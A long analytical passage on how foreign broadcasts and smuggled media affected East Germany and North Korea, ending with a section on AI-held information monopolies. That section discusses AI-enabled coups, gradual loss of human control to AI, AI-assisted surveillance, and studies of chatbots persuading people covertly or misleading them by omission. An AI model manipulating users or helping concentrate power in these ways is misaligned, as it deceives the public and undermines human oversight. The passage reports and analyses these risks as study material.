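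The method works only if Dresden did not differ from the other districts in another way that affected opinions. It did not stand out on 24 social and economic measures, from housing space to air pollution, and its vote for the Communist-led Socialist Unity Party in 1946, before television, was close to the average. People had not moved to get better reception either, since housing was so scarce that East Germans moved to another county only about once every 64 years. Still, the survey included just one district without a signal, so anything peculiar to Dresden could be mistaken for an effect of television. The best answer to this objection is a 1984 survey that included 167 people in Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also mostly had no signal. When Kern and Hainmueller used Greifswald in place of Dresden, they again found that viewers were more supportive of the regime.

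### An evening away from socialism

One possible reason uncensored television made people think better of the East German dictatorship is that it put them off the West by showing them unemployment, crime and drug abuse. Viewers felt about 0.17 points less attached to West Germany on a five-point scale, but chance could explain a difference that small.

Kern and Hainmueller prefer a simpler explanation, that people watched mainly for entertainment. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and the historian Stefan Wolle wrote that each night its people "collectively emigrated" to the West in front of their screens. Viewers were about 0.40 points more satisfied with their options for spending free time on a five-point scale, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Surveys of viewing habits also found that East Germans wanted more entertainment and less politics from their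 own state channels. Western films and quiz shows may have helped the government by making daily hardships such as queuing easier to bear. South Korean dramas smuggled into North Korea could have the same effect.

Entertainment can also make people want things their government cannot provide. *Disempowering a Dictatorship*, the introduction to a history of East German media and consumer culture, argues that Western popular culture undermined the regime, which let in more of it during the 1970s and 1980s. Friehe and colleagues cite a study by Hyll and Schneider that found higher material aspirations among East Germans who could watch Western television. People with higher material aspirations can still tolerate their government. The 1988–89 survey measured the balance of these influences at one moment, when almost nobody expected the regime to fall.

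### Applications to leave

East Germans had no legal right to emigrate, but some applied for exit visas at the risk of dismissal or prosecution. An application was therefore a stronger sign of discontent than a questionnaire answer. In 1988, people in the Dresden district filed 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. But rates also varied greatly among districts that had a signal, from 2.4 in Schwerin to 11.8 in East Berlin, so television was not the only influence.

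A comparison within the Dresden district is more informative. In the mid-1980s the East German postal service mapped reception there county by county. In every year from 1985 to 1988, the application rate was highest in counties without a signal, lower in those with partial reception, and lowest in those with full reception. Counties without a signal averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. The pattern fits Kern and Hainmueller's explanation well, although it rests on 16 counties. It may also partly reflect differences between city and country, since the city of Dresden had no signal and the districts with the next highest rates contained East Germany's other big cities.

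Officials eventually noticed that television kept people content. In Weissenberg, a town that had put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials told their superiors that residents had become "more positive" about the state and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. These officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate. In Marienberg, an order to remove a dish that served 4,000 households set off large protests, and local party officials there also wanted to keep it. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, legalised almost all private dishes. It apparently even considered building relay stations to bring the West German signal to Dresden.

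These disputes suggest another reason for Dresden's discontent. People there knew they were missing West German television and complained to the authorities about it. If some of them were angry because other East Germans could watch it, comparing Dresden with places that had reception exaggerates how much television reconciled its viewers to the regime. Dresden might have been no unhappier than Leipzig if nobody in the country had been able to watch.

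### Did television spread the protests of 1989?

In the summer and autumn of 1989, large numbers of East Germans left for the West. State television distorted or ignored much of this, as viewers could tell from West German news. In *Sometimes less is more*, Gläßel and Paula (2020) compared the content of West German news with weekly surveys of what people thought of state television. They found that viewers disapproved of the censorship when conflicting Western reports exposed it, and that this fuelled outrage in the weeks before the revolution. West German television may thus have made life more tolerable in quiet times but made the government's lies more obvious in a crisis.

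The argument that West German television spread the protests depends on political scientists' theory of informational cascades. According to this theory, a large turnout reveals that many people dislike the government, which makes the next march look safer and more worthwhile to anyone who hears about it. East German media first ignored the protests and then blamed a few "antisocial thugs", while West German television reported them. If the theory is right and television was the main source of this information, protests should have spread faster where people could watch West German broadcasts.

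Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, tested whether West German television affected how quickly or deeply protest spread by matching counties without a signal to similar counties with one. He found no evidence that it did. In a separate survey of college students, those who watched West German television were no more likely to have protested. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) raises the possibility that the matched counties differed in some other way, but suggests no specific difference.

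Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern then used much more detailed data in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (2015). They estimated signal strength across the country from the terrain and the position of the transmitters, and collected records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. These records came largely from the secret police and from the interior ministry, which compiled daily police reports. Many studies instead count protests from newspaper reports, which could make protests look more common wherever journalists were working. After adjusting for more than 20 differences between counties, they again found no effect of access to West German television on protests. The result was the same when they let the effect differ before and after the Wall fell, looked only at each county's first protest, or allowed for protests spreading from one county to the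 next, as they explain in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015).

Given these results, a large difference between areas with and without a signal is unlikely. A moderate one would be easier to miss because so few counties lacked a signal. West German newsreaders also were not giving East German protesters instructions, whereas the BBC seems to have helped coordinate the Italian partisans.

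### News that travels without a signal

People in Dresden who could not watch West German television could still hear its news from a cousin in Leipzig, a colleague back from a trip or a friend on the telephone. When this happened, the area without a signal was not fully cut off from the broadcasts, so comparing it with an area that had a signal measures only the added effect of getting the news directly.

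Suppose that 2% of people who have not heard about a big demonstration join the next one, compared with 6% of those who have. In areas with a West German television signal, 90% hear about it, so 5.6% take part. In areas without a signal, 70% hear about it from others, so 4.8% take part. Comparing the two areas suggests that television raised participation by 0.8 percentage points. But if no East German had been able to watch, people would have had much less news to pass on. If only 20% had heard about the demonstration, 2.8% would have taken part. The real effect of television in areas with a signal would then be 2.8 points, more than three times what the comparison suggests. Allowing for the spread of protests between neighbouring counties corrects some of this error, but not the part caused by news that reached the whole country within a day or two.

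Other research supports the idea that personal contact mattered. When an uprising spread across East Germany within days in June 1953, people on both sides blamed or credited RIAS, an American-run radio station in West Berlin. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, found no evidence that protests spread further where the station's signal was stronger, and think that social ties probably played an important part. Stegmann (2018) studied a 1972 policy that made it easier for West Germans to visit some East German districts than others. The districts with fewer restrictions received more visitors, who could bring news and answer questions about it, and saw more protest in 1989.

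A viewer could tell a friend that thousands of people had marched in Leipzig, but couldn't pass on the pleasure of a film. Comparisons between districts with and without West German television should therefore capture most of the effect of entertainment but only part of the effect of news. This is a reason to doubt that West German television strengthened the regime overall, even if Kern and Hainmueller are right about the difference between Dresden and elsewhere.

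### How viewers voted afterwards

Friehe and colleagues studied how former viewers voted once elections were free. They compared state and federal election results from 1990 to 1999 in 79 municipalities in Saxony that had lacked a West German television signal with results in 347 that had received one. By then everyone could watch the same channels, so any difference should come from earlier viewing.

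In 1990, turnout was 2.8 percentage points higher in municipalities that had been able to receive West German television. Left-wing extremist parties did about 1.1 points worse there, and right-wing ones about 0.2 points worse. By the end of the decade, the left-wing gap had disappeared and the right-wing gap had grown to about 0.4 points, a noticeable difference for parties that averaged 2.6% of the vote. The result for the left mostly reflects lower support among former viewers for the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party. Friehe and colleagues count the PDS as extremist because the domestic intelligence service was monitoring it.

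The evidence is weaker than a sample of 426 municipalities would normally provide, because the municipalities belonged to only 13 counties and Friehe and colleagues assigned access to television by county. The places without a signal were also all near the Polish or Czech border, and none was near the old border with West Germany. The researchers adjusted for this but had few comparable places to work with.

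These findings are mostly compatible with Kern and Hainmueller's. Kern and Hainmueller studied young people in eight districts under a dictatorship that looked permanent, and asked them how they felt about it. Friehe and colleagues studied voters of all ages in one state after the dictatorship had ended. West German television might have made life in East Germany bearable for a student in 1988 while also teaching her how elections and opposition parties worked. She could then vote for a Western party in 1990 even if she had not disliked her life in 1988.

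In the published version of their study, *Media's role in the making of a democrat*, Friehe and colleagues add survey evidence that people with access to Western television were less loyal to the socialist regime. This contradicts Kern and Hainmueller on almost the same question, and the difference between the dictatorship and the 1990s can't explain the conflict. Kern and Hainmueller say other questions in their survey gave similar results, and they have supporting evidence on exit visas. But both teams rely largely on the same gap in reception around Dresden, where a modest effect could easily look different with another survey or set of adjustments.

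Television may have had a more lasting influence on how people saw outsiders. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka counted 236 press reports of murder, attempted murder and arson against foreigners in the former East Germany between January 1991 and June 1993. Counties that had lacked a West German signal had 3.1 such crimes per 100,000 residents, compared with 1.5 elsewhere. West German television had shown far more of other countries than East German television, which might explain the difference, although they could not test this. They estimated, after adjustment, that access to West German television reduced these crimes by 1.9 per 100,000 residents, which is more than the average rate of 1.7. That effect seems implausibly large for television alone, and the estimate depends on rare crimes in 25 counties.

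### An effect on the whole country at once

Comparing districts can show whether people who could receive West German television thought or acted differently from people who could not, but it misses any effect that was the same for both groups. In December 1982, for example, East German state television added entertainment and sport to stop its viewers from switching to Western channels. People in Dresden received the new programmes too, so West German television affected what they could watch even though its signal did not reach them. Party leaders who watched the Western news, or worried about who else was watching, also made decisions that applied everywhere.

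The opening of the Berlin Wall is the most important example. On 9 November 1989 a member of the Politburo announced new travel rules, and West German television interpreted them on the evening news. *Window to the West*, Buhl's account written shortly after the events, reports that many East Berliners soon went to the Wall to see for themselves. Most were still sceptical after decades without free movement. But the belief that the border was open could help to make it so, because guards could send home a few dozen people but not many thousands. Unlike the Hungarians who had expected an American army in 1956, East Berliners who thought the border might be open, and expected others to think so too, only had to turn up. A comparison between Dresden and Leipzig would not reveal any part television played in opening the Wall, because people from both cities could now cross.

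## Smuggled media and foreign radio in North Korea

News and entertainment from outside reach North Koreans mainly on memory sticks and cards smuggled over the Chinese border, and through foreign radio. The state runs every television channel, radio station and newspaper, and almost nobody has access to the internet. Most East Germans could watch West German television without breaking the law, but a North Korean who watches a South Korean drama risks years in a labour camp. The evidence about audiences is also much poorer than for East Germany, where an institute handed out anonymous questionnaires. Most of what outsiders know about North Korean audiences comes from people who escaped and from news outlets with secret sources inside the country.

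### From Seoul to a viewer

Each month, staff at Unification Media Group, a South Korean non-profit, choose dramas, songs and news for North Koreans and load them onto USB sticks and micro-SD cards. They sort these by how risky the contents are to view, according to the BBC's *North and South Korea are in an underground war*. Low-risk sticks hold pop songs and dramas, such as a Netflix romance series, and high-risk ones hold programmes about democracy and human rights. The group sends them to the Chinese border, where trusted partners carry them across the river into North Korea. Kang Gyuri, who ran a fishing business in the North and fled by boat in 2023, learned that some sticks came in boxes of fruit.

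Traders inside the country used to sell foreign recordings openly in markets. Lee Kwang-baek, the group's director, says that since the state toughened its laws in 2020, people can get recordings only from someone they trust. Kang and her friends swapped sticks. Copying is much easier than it was for Soviet samizdat typists, who got about six copies from each typing. Anyone with a computer can copy a drama series in minutes, and the last copy is as good as the first. How far a recording spreads therefore depends mostly on how many people dare to keep it and pass it on.

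South Korean dramas seem to persuade North Koreans largely through details that their makers took for granted. North Korean propaganda describes Southerners as poor and oppressed, but the characters in the dramas live in high-rise flats and eat in expensive restaurants. Hannah Oh, who escaped in 2019, remembers a sitcom in which debt collectors chased a man but nobody punished his family. At an event described in 38 North's *The Importance of Foreign Information Access in North Korea* (2025), she said that in North Korea the state condemns the whole family if one person "sins". A scriptwriter in Seoul had no reason to invent this detail for North Koreans, which may have made it easier to believe than a lecture on human rights. By contrast, many Hungarians distrusted Radio Free Europe because it was so obviously trying to convince them.

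### What radio adds

News on a memory stick is old by the time it has crossed the border and passed through several hands. Radio is the only medium that can bring current news to the whole country, and listening leaves no trace, as 38 North's *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information* points out. The authorities can still find the radio itself. The law requires every set to be fixed to state stations, though Liberty in North Korea's *Foreign Media in North Korea* says that people can alter one fairly easily. Some people use smuggled sets instead. Most listen late at night or early in the morning, when a surprise inspection is less likely.

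Like the dramas, radio could surprise people with things South Koreans found ordinary. Paek Yosep, who defected in 2003, was shocked to hear South Korean stations report protests against their own government. Kim Ki-sung, who listened for ten years before he fled in 1999, learned that the South had enough cars to cause traffic jams. Both men now work for groups in Seoul that send information to North Koreans, and they told their stories in The Independent's *Teams sending uncensored news into North Korea now face major crisis* (2025).

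Radio could also tell North Koreans about their own country. Radio Free Asia, an American-funded station founded in 1996, did this "surrogate broadcasting" through a network of journalists based mostly in Seoul. Several other news outlets have sources inside the North, and people near the border can use smuggled phones on the Chinese network. News of an arrest in a border town could thus reach Seoul and return by radio to a city on the other side of the country, much as news of Polish strikes had once spread through Jacek Kuroń's telephone. Kuroń could ring a strike committee to check a report, but journalists in Seoul seldom have such a good way to check theirs. In Columbia Journalism Review's *A Secret Program Allowed VOA to Broadcast Television into North Korea* (2025), academics and journalists in Seoul complained that American-funded stations relied too much on low-ranking defectors,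 who had reasons to exaggerate. Journalists at the stations rejected the criticism.

American broadcasters also sent television into North Korea for a short time. In January 2023 the Voice of America began broadcasting a 25-minute discussion programme four times a week from South Korean state towers near the border. Radio Free Asia added a 20-minute documentary in April 2024. South Korea's government had been sending television across the border for years, and Kang watched it at night on a set smuggled in from China.

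### Controlling devices and words

North Korea jams foreign stations and has required radios to have fixed tuning since 2006. Anyone with a radio that tunes freely faces up to three months in a labour camp, and post offices inspect radios every year, according to Daily NK, Unification Media Group's news service. A task force called Group 109, which includes security officials, prosecutors and ruling party members, also searches homes without notice or warrants and checks computers, radios and televisions. The UN human rights office describes these searches in *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), which draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses.

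Mobile phones have given the state another means of control. By 2022 perhaps 50% to 80% of the population owned one. North Korean phones generally can't make international calls, and their operating system lets users open only approved state media, though people have written programs to get round this. In late 2024 Daily NK smuggled out a phone that automatically replaced South Korean forms of words with their North Korean equivalents when somebody typed them. Before she escaped, Kang had to hand her phone to "youth crackdown squads", who patrolled the streets and checked her messages for South Korean expressions.

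In 2020 the government adopted the Law on Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture. The law reportedly allows up to ten years of hard labour for watching, keeping or spreading foreign films and music, and up to five for using unauthorised radio and television channels. People who spread large amounts of foreign content face life in a labour camp or death. The German radio decree of 1939 also punished spreading foreign content most severely. The government added a law on educating young people in 2021 and a language law in 2023 that forbids South Korean slang, phrases and fonts.

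Before the pandemic, people could often bribe officials to avoid punishment. Escapees told the UN human rights office that the authorities used to release those caught with foreign media after "revolutionary" education, but that penalties have since become much harsher. In an earlier UN report based on interviews with 175 escapees, people also described Group 109 watching ordinary citizens more closely (The Korea Times, 2025).

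### Executions

The most detailed figures on executions come from the Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organisation in Seoul. *Mapping North Korea's Executions Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 144 cases of executions and death sentences in Kim Jong Un's first 13 years in power. It compares the 1,783 days before North Korea closed its border on 30 January 2020 with the 1,783 days after. Cases involving foreign culture, religion or "superstition" rose from 4 to 14, and the number of people condemned in them rose from 7 to 38. Because the category includes Bibles and fortune-telling as well as South Korean dramas, the number condemned over foreign media alone may be well below 38.

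The increase could also come partly from a change in sources. Lee and colleagues used their own interviews with 880 escapees and reports from five news outlets. Only seven of the 880 had left the North after the border closed, so the later cases must come largely from the outlets, two of which were founded in 2023. But more reporting overall should have raised the count for every crime, and murder cases fell from nine to five. The outlets may have been more interested in executions over foreign dramas than in executions for murder. But escapees also told the UN human rights office that executions for distributing unauthorised media had increased from 2020, so the rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

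Of the 129 executions whose type Lee and colleagues could establish, 94 were public. One took place in South Pyongan Province in January 2022, according to Daily NK sources cited in DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026). The authorities executed a woman in her twenties, the daughter of a senior state security official, and her boyfriend for watching and sharing South Korean films and programmes. They ordered about 300 residents to attend. Around 20 people accused of borrowing or sharing the woman's recordings had to sit in the front row, and officials arrested all of them afterwards.

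The execution made the danger common knowledge, since everyone in the crowd saw everyone else learn what could happen to them. It also revealed that about twenty neighbours had shared the same forbidden recordings. Those neighbours might have gained some confidence if they had discovered this themselves, but they learned it as the state was arresting them.

### Asking the people who left

Two surveys reported by 38 North give very different figures for how many North Koreans could hear foreign radio. In 2010 the research company InterMedia questioned 250 escapees and North Korean businesspeople in China and found that 77% had a radio that could receive foreign stations. In 2022 Unification Media Group questioned 100 people inside North Korea and found that about one in five had a radio they could tune freely.

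The two surveys covered different kinds of people, so the gap between their results does not show that the crackdown removed most of the radios. People doing business in China had money, contacts and a chance to buy a radio there. The respondents inside the country were only those whom a group in Seoul could reach secretly and who were willing to answer, and some may have hidden a radio from the interviewer. With only 100 respondents, the figure from inside the country would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the group had picked them at random.

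Not everyone who owns a radio uses it to hear the news. Recent American-funded surveys of defectors and travellers found that about 5% had listened regularly to the Voice of America and 7.5% to Radio Free Asia. News could travel further by word of mouth, since almost half of Radio Free Asia's listeners in a 2022 survey said they shared what they heard with family, friends or neighbours. If 7.5% of a town listens and half of them each tell three people who haven't heard the news, it reaches about 19% of the town. The true figure is probably lower, because people who trust one another often have the same friends.

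Escapees differ from the people who stay. Of the 880 whom the Transitional Justice Working Group interviewed, 683 were women, and 646 came from North Hamgyong and Ryanggang, north-eastern provinces on the Chinese border. Only 39 came from Pyongyang, the capital. Living near the border makes it easier to escape, get memory sticks and use Chinese phones. Surveys of escapees therefore mainly reflect conditions in the places where foreign media are easiest to find.

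Foreign media may also influence who leaves. Sokeel Park, whose organisation Liberty in North Korea distributes such media, says that most recent escapees credit foreign media with motivating them to leave. If half of all North Koreans watched foreign dramas and viewers were three times as likely to escape as everyone else, 75% of escapees would be viewers, and a survey of escapees would overstate the audience by half. Such a survey also leaves out viewers who stayed because they were content or afraid to leave.

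Most North Koreans who watched South Korean films and programmes must have stayed in the country. Kang says that almost everyone she knew watched them, but only 236 escapees reached South Korea in 2024, from a population of 26 million. Most escapees who have arrived since 2020 had left the North before the border closed or had been working abroad. Fences and guards explain much of why so few people escape. But Kang also said that frustrated young people watched "as a way to forget reality", and similar entertainment may have made East Germans more tolerant of their government.

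### The broadcasts of 2025 fall silent

At the start of 2025, 11 radio stations aimed at North Korea were on the air at 11 pm, on 25 frequencies. In March President Trump signed an order to dismantle the agency that funded the Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and both stopped their Korean radio broadcasts. In June South Koreans elected Lee Jae-myung, who wanted to ease tension with the North. In early July, four stations believed to belong to South Korea's intelligence service went off the air. One of them, Echo of Hope, had broadcast without a pause since 1973, whatever the state of relations between the two Koreas.

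By then only five stations were still broadcasting at 11 pm, on six frequencies. Total daily broadcast hours had fallen from 415 to 89, according to 38 North. This total counts each frequency separately, so a one-hour programme on four frequencies adds four hours. The number of different programmes therefore fell less sharply than the total, but the duplicate broadcasts had been listeners' main protection against jamming.

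Suppose North Korea can jam 20 frequencies at once. If broadcasters use 25, a patient listener can find the five that get through every night, but if they use only six, North Korea can block them all. The small private stations that remain often use a single frequency, so one successful jammer can silence such a station.

*The Changing Korean Broadcasting Landscape* (Wagner, 2025), a shortwave enthusiast's account, reports that the South Korean defence ministry's station, Voice of Freedom, closed too, on 31 August. It had supplied 24 of the remaining 89 hours, and its closure left about 65, which fits 38 North's later estimate that broadcasting had fallen by 85%. KBS Hanminjok Radio, which has links to the South Korean government, provided 54 of those hours. Most of the rest came from a half-hour BBC programme on weekdays and three private stations. One of these, Free North Korea Radio, has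 a staff of five defectors and broadcasts for two hours a day. The private stations depended largely on American funds that the Trump administration was trying to cut. American and South Korean television broadcasts to the North had ended.

Memory sticks could not easily make up for the lost broadcasts. During the pandemic North Korea had built new electric fences along the Chinese border, and smuggling had become much harder. In 2025 South Korea also banned activists from sending sticks and leaflets by balloon across its border with the North.

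Daily NK's sources reported that North Korea did not tell its people that Radio Free Asia had gone off the air, and did not step up its searches for radios. Keeping quiet made sense, because an announcement would have told people who had never listened that the station existed. South Korean officials also said that the North had stopped jamming South Korean radio. If so, the surviving South Korean programmes may for a time have been easier to hear than the fall from 25 frequencies to six suggests, although the North could resume jamming at any time.

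### A partial return

In January 2026 Radio Free Asia announced it would revive its Korean service. It planned to publish online first and then broadcast one original radio programme a week, with four reporters in Seoul, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The service had employed nearly 50 people before the cuts. RedTech's *Radio Free Asia resumes China language broadcasts* quotes the station's president as saying the service returned in December, perhaps because its staff had started work by then. By October 2026 the service was again publishing Korean news online.

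The Voice of America also came back. Ford (2026) reports in *US: Judge orders VOA employees to be reinstated* that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to restart it and reinstate more than 1,000 employees. On 29 April a contributor to the radio hobbyists' website SWLing Post recorded a Korean-language programme from its transmitter in the Philippines. The signal was very strong on a receiver in South Korea, though a nearby jammer might have interfered with reception in Pyongyang. The second part of *The Changing Korean Broadcasting Landscape* (2026) reports that Free North Korea Radio and a few other private and Christian stations were still broadcasting at the start of the year.

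South Korea's government has defended its own withdrawal from cross-border broadcasting as a way of reducing tension. In July 2025 Chung Dong-young, its minister for relations with the North, dismissed cross-border radio and loudspeakers as "a relic of the Cold War", The Independent reported. The government had already switched off the loudspeakers that played pop songs and news across the border. In return, the North switched off its own loudspeakers and, by the South's account, stopped jamming, but it still refused to resume talks.

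The calm ended in September 2026, when land mines injured three South Korean soldiers in the zone between the two countries, where the North had been fortifying its side, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea to resume propaganda loudspeaker broadcasts toward S. Korea* (2026). In October the North Korean leader's sister, Kim Yo-jong, said that loudspeakers facing the South would be ready along the whole border by the end of the month. She was objecting to the warning broadcasts and shots that South Korean troops had used against North Korean soldiers who crossed the dividing line. On 1 November the South's military said it had not confirmed that any of the loudspeakers were in use, as Kim (2026) reports in *Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October*.

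The two sides quarrelled over mines and fortifications more than a year after the South had cut its broadcasts, which is some evidence that foreign broadcasts were not the main cause of tension. The cuts may still have helped, since the same quarrel might have been more dangerous with loudspeakers on both sides. In *미 전문가들 “북, 의도적 긴장 고조…상황 악화 원치 않을 것”* (2026), a Korean-language Radio Free Asia report on the dispute, former American intelligence officer Sydney Seiler called the North's loudspeakers a symbolic response that does no physical harm and is fairly easy to reverse. South Korea's broadcasts are just as easy to reverse, which makes them convenient to give up in a negotiation. But stations that can be shut down after an election in Seoul may also be off the air in a crisis, when North Koreans would need them most.

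### Why doubt has not become opposition

Foreign media have led at least some North Koreans to doubt their government, and some of them have escaped. Yet the country has no known dissidents or political opposition. Park does not expect viewers to gather in protest, which would be too dangerous, but hopes some will carry out individual acts of resistance. Lee Young-hyeon, a defector who runs a website for North Koreans abroad, says he does not expect his readers to launch an uprising either.

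Fear of punishment might be enough to explain this, but watching in secret adds another obstacle. Suppose that 60% of the adults in a town watch South Korean dramas and have stopped believing what the state says about the South. A woman who swaps USB sticks with four friends knows that those four watch. But she chose them because she thought they would, so she can't infer much from them about the other people in her street. She could believe that she belongs to a tiny minority even though most adults in the town share her doubts.

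Finding out would mean asking people, any of whom might inform on her. If each person has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one informs is about 10% for five people and about 64% for 50. Someone who would never try to organise a meeting may therefore still think swapping dramas with a few friends is worth the risk. After the crackdown began, Kang and her friends stopped discussing foreign media with anyone they were not really close to.

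Sharing a stick reveals only a limited amount about a friend's politics, since plenty of people enjoy a love story without wanting to overthrow the government. Passing on the *Chronicle of Current Events* in Moscow, by contrast, clearly showed an interest in political prisoners. Kang and her friends talked about actors, pop stars and how developed the South's economy was, but even then they could not openly criticise their own government. Sharing one of the high-risk sticks about democracy would reveal much more about a person's views, which is also why fewer people are likely to do it.

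The crackdown has removed some of the ways in which strangers could recognise one another as viewers of foreign media. When traders sold foreign recordings openly, anyone walking through a market could see other people buying them. South Korean slang, clothes and hairstyles also showed passers-by that somebody else had been watching, a little like the Vs on the walls of occupied Europe. The language law, the street patrols and the phone that replaces words all suppress these signs, although the authorities may have been more worried about imitation of the South than about viewers recognising one another. Foreign media could therefore reach as many viewers as before while giving them less shared knowledge that others are watching too.

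Even if North Koreans discovered how many others shared their doubts, they would still have few ways to act together. Poland had the Church, large shipyards and KOR's published telephone numbers, while North Korea has no independent organisations. Everyone must join a body tied to the ruling party and attend weekly self-criticism sessions. Nobody may travel to another province without a permit, so a courier could not easily move between regions as Solidarity's did in 1980.

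Outsiders might not hear about a small opposition group if one existed. Lee and colleagues found that death penalty cases for political offences rose from 4 to 13 after the border closed, and think the state may be responding to growing discontent. The offences they list include "forming a private group", so some North Koreans may have tried to organise, although the authorities could also have used the charge against people who had merely met.

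## What AI adds to an information monopoly

No AI-held monopoly on information exists yet. In such a monopoly, an AI system that people no longer control, or a small group ruling through an AI system, would run all the legal channels of news and public speech. Earlier monopolies leaked information partly because they needed so many people to run them. Radio Gdańsk gave Radio Free Europe its first hint of the Polish unrest in 1970, and somebody inside the Soviet party must have passed on the internal documents that Roy Medvedev circulated in his *Political Diary*. If AI wrote the bulletins and kept the files, fewer people could leak information.

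### A coup or a slow loss of control

A small group could get such a monopoly through what researchers call an AI-enabled coup. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and censors, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. If AI systems did most of their work, the few people in charge of the systems could seize power and keep it with much less cooperation from others. They would want the monopoly for the usual reasons, to hide what they were doing and to keep their opponents from finding one another.

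People could also lose control to AI systems, either suddenly or by degrees. Kulveit and colleagues called the slow version "gradual disempowerment" in 2025, and Jedlička (2026) summarises and criticises their argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over work and economic decisions and to produce more and more of the culture, possibly exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. An efficient AI bureaucracy would leave citizens little part in politics. People would get more of their news and ideas from systems that had stopped serving their interests, even if nobody planned any censorship.

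Jedlička objects that accounts like this show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, even though people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. This is a good objection to the early stages of the story. But organised opposition depends on people learning that others object too, so such opposition would be much weaker once the monopoly was in place.

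*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, raises a different objection, that if AI systems do what their owners want, at least the owners should stay in charge. The author guesses that everybody gradually losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The notes also argue that people who still have money will decide which culture sells, and will copy those who visibly flourish. Others reply that culture shapes what people want. Consumers also need alternatives, and East Germans could prefer Western television to their own only because the signal reached them.

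The two routes could merge. A group that used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and might have few human officials left to check what the AI was doing.

### Watching everyone

Human police can listen to only a small share of what people say. If 20 million people each spent 20 minutes a day on the phone, listening to every call would take more than 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts. In 1980 Jacek Kuroń got round the police on his own line by using his neighbours' telephones. Software that transcribed calls and analysed the text could cover the neighbours' lines too. North Korea's phones, which replace South Korean expressions as people type, already automate a little of this work.

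Researchers now use AI to read amounts of text that would once have required many people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used GPT-4o for most of the work of counting the factual claims that AI models made in 91,000 conversations. In a test, its counts matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations that Americans had with its chatbot, Claude, in one week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's method protected users' privacy, but a secret police force could run a similar analysis without that protection.

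Sorting conversations by topic is much easier than picking out the people who might organise a protest. Suppose a country of 20 million adults has 20,000 such people. A system that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list about 218,000 people, of whom only about one in twelve is a real organiser. Human police would struggle to investigate that many, but an AI system could examine each one more closely, and a ruthless government might threaten them all. The system would also miss anything said out of reach of a microphone, such as a conversation between two people walking without their phones.

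### Answering each person

A state newspaper prints the same lie for everybody, so readers who recognise the lie know that their neighbours have seen it too. A chatbot can give each person a different answer in private and respond to their objections. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI conversations are by having almost 77,000 British adults each talk about politics with one of 19 models. In the main groups, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

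Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background increased the shift in opinion by less than half a percentage point on average. The most effective instruction to the models was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

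AI can now beat very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come largely from the number of claims it can make, and the people it talked to were bad at telling which were false.

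People in all these experiments had agreed to a political conversation. Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who had not. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted in naturally. At the end, some of the others had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by about one point, which could easily have been chance, although a broader measure found a small effect.

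One reason was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer them towards economics. But people whose conversations gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than those whose conversations gave it fewer. A passing remark about basic income is probably much less persuasive than an argument.

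A ruler with a monopoly would have some advantages over the researchers. People could not switch to another chatbot, as the researchers' users could have. The possibility of losing customers this way is one reason a company might hesitate to manipulate them. The ruler could also make political conversations with the chatbot compulsory, much as North Korea requires weekly self-criticism sessions. Finally, the ruler could block other news, which everyone in these studies could still get. Soviet travellers who did not listen to Western radio mostly accepted the official story of the Korean airliner.

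A chatbot can also mislead by leaving things out, which none of these experiments measured. A woman who asks whether workers in the next town are on strike may have no opinion to change. If the chatbot tells her that the factory is closed for repairs, it has kept her from learning something she was ready to act on. Withholding information in this way could matter more than persuasion. The government takes some risk, though, because her brother might ask the same question, get a different answer and mention it to her.

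### False crowds

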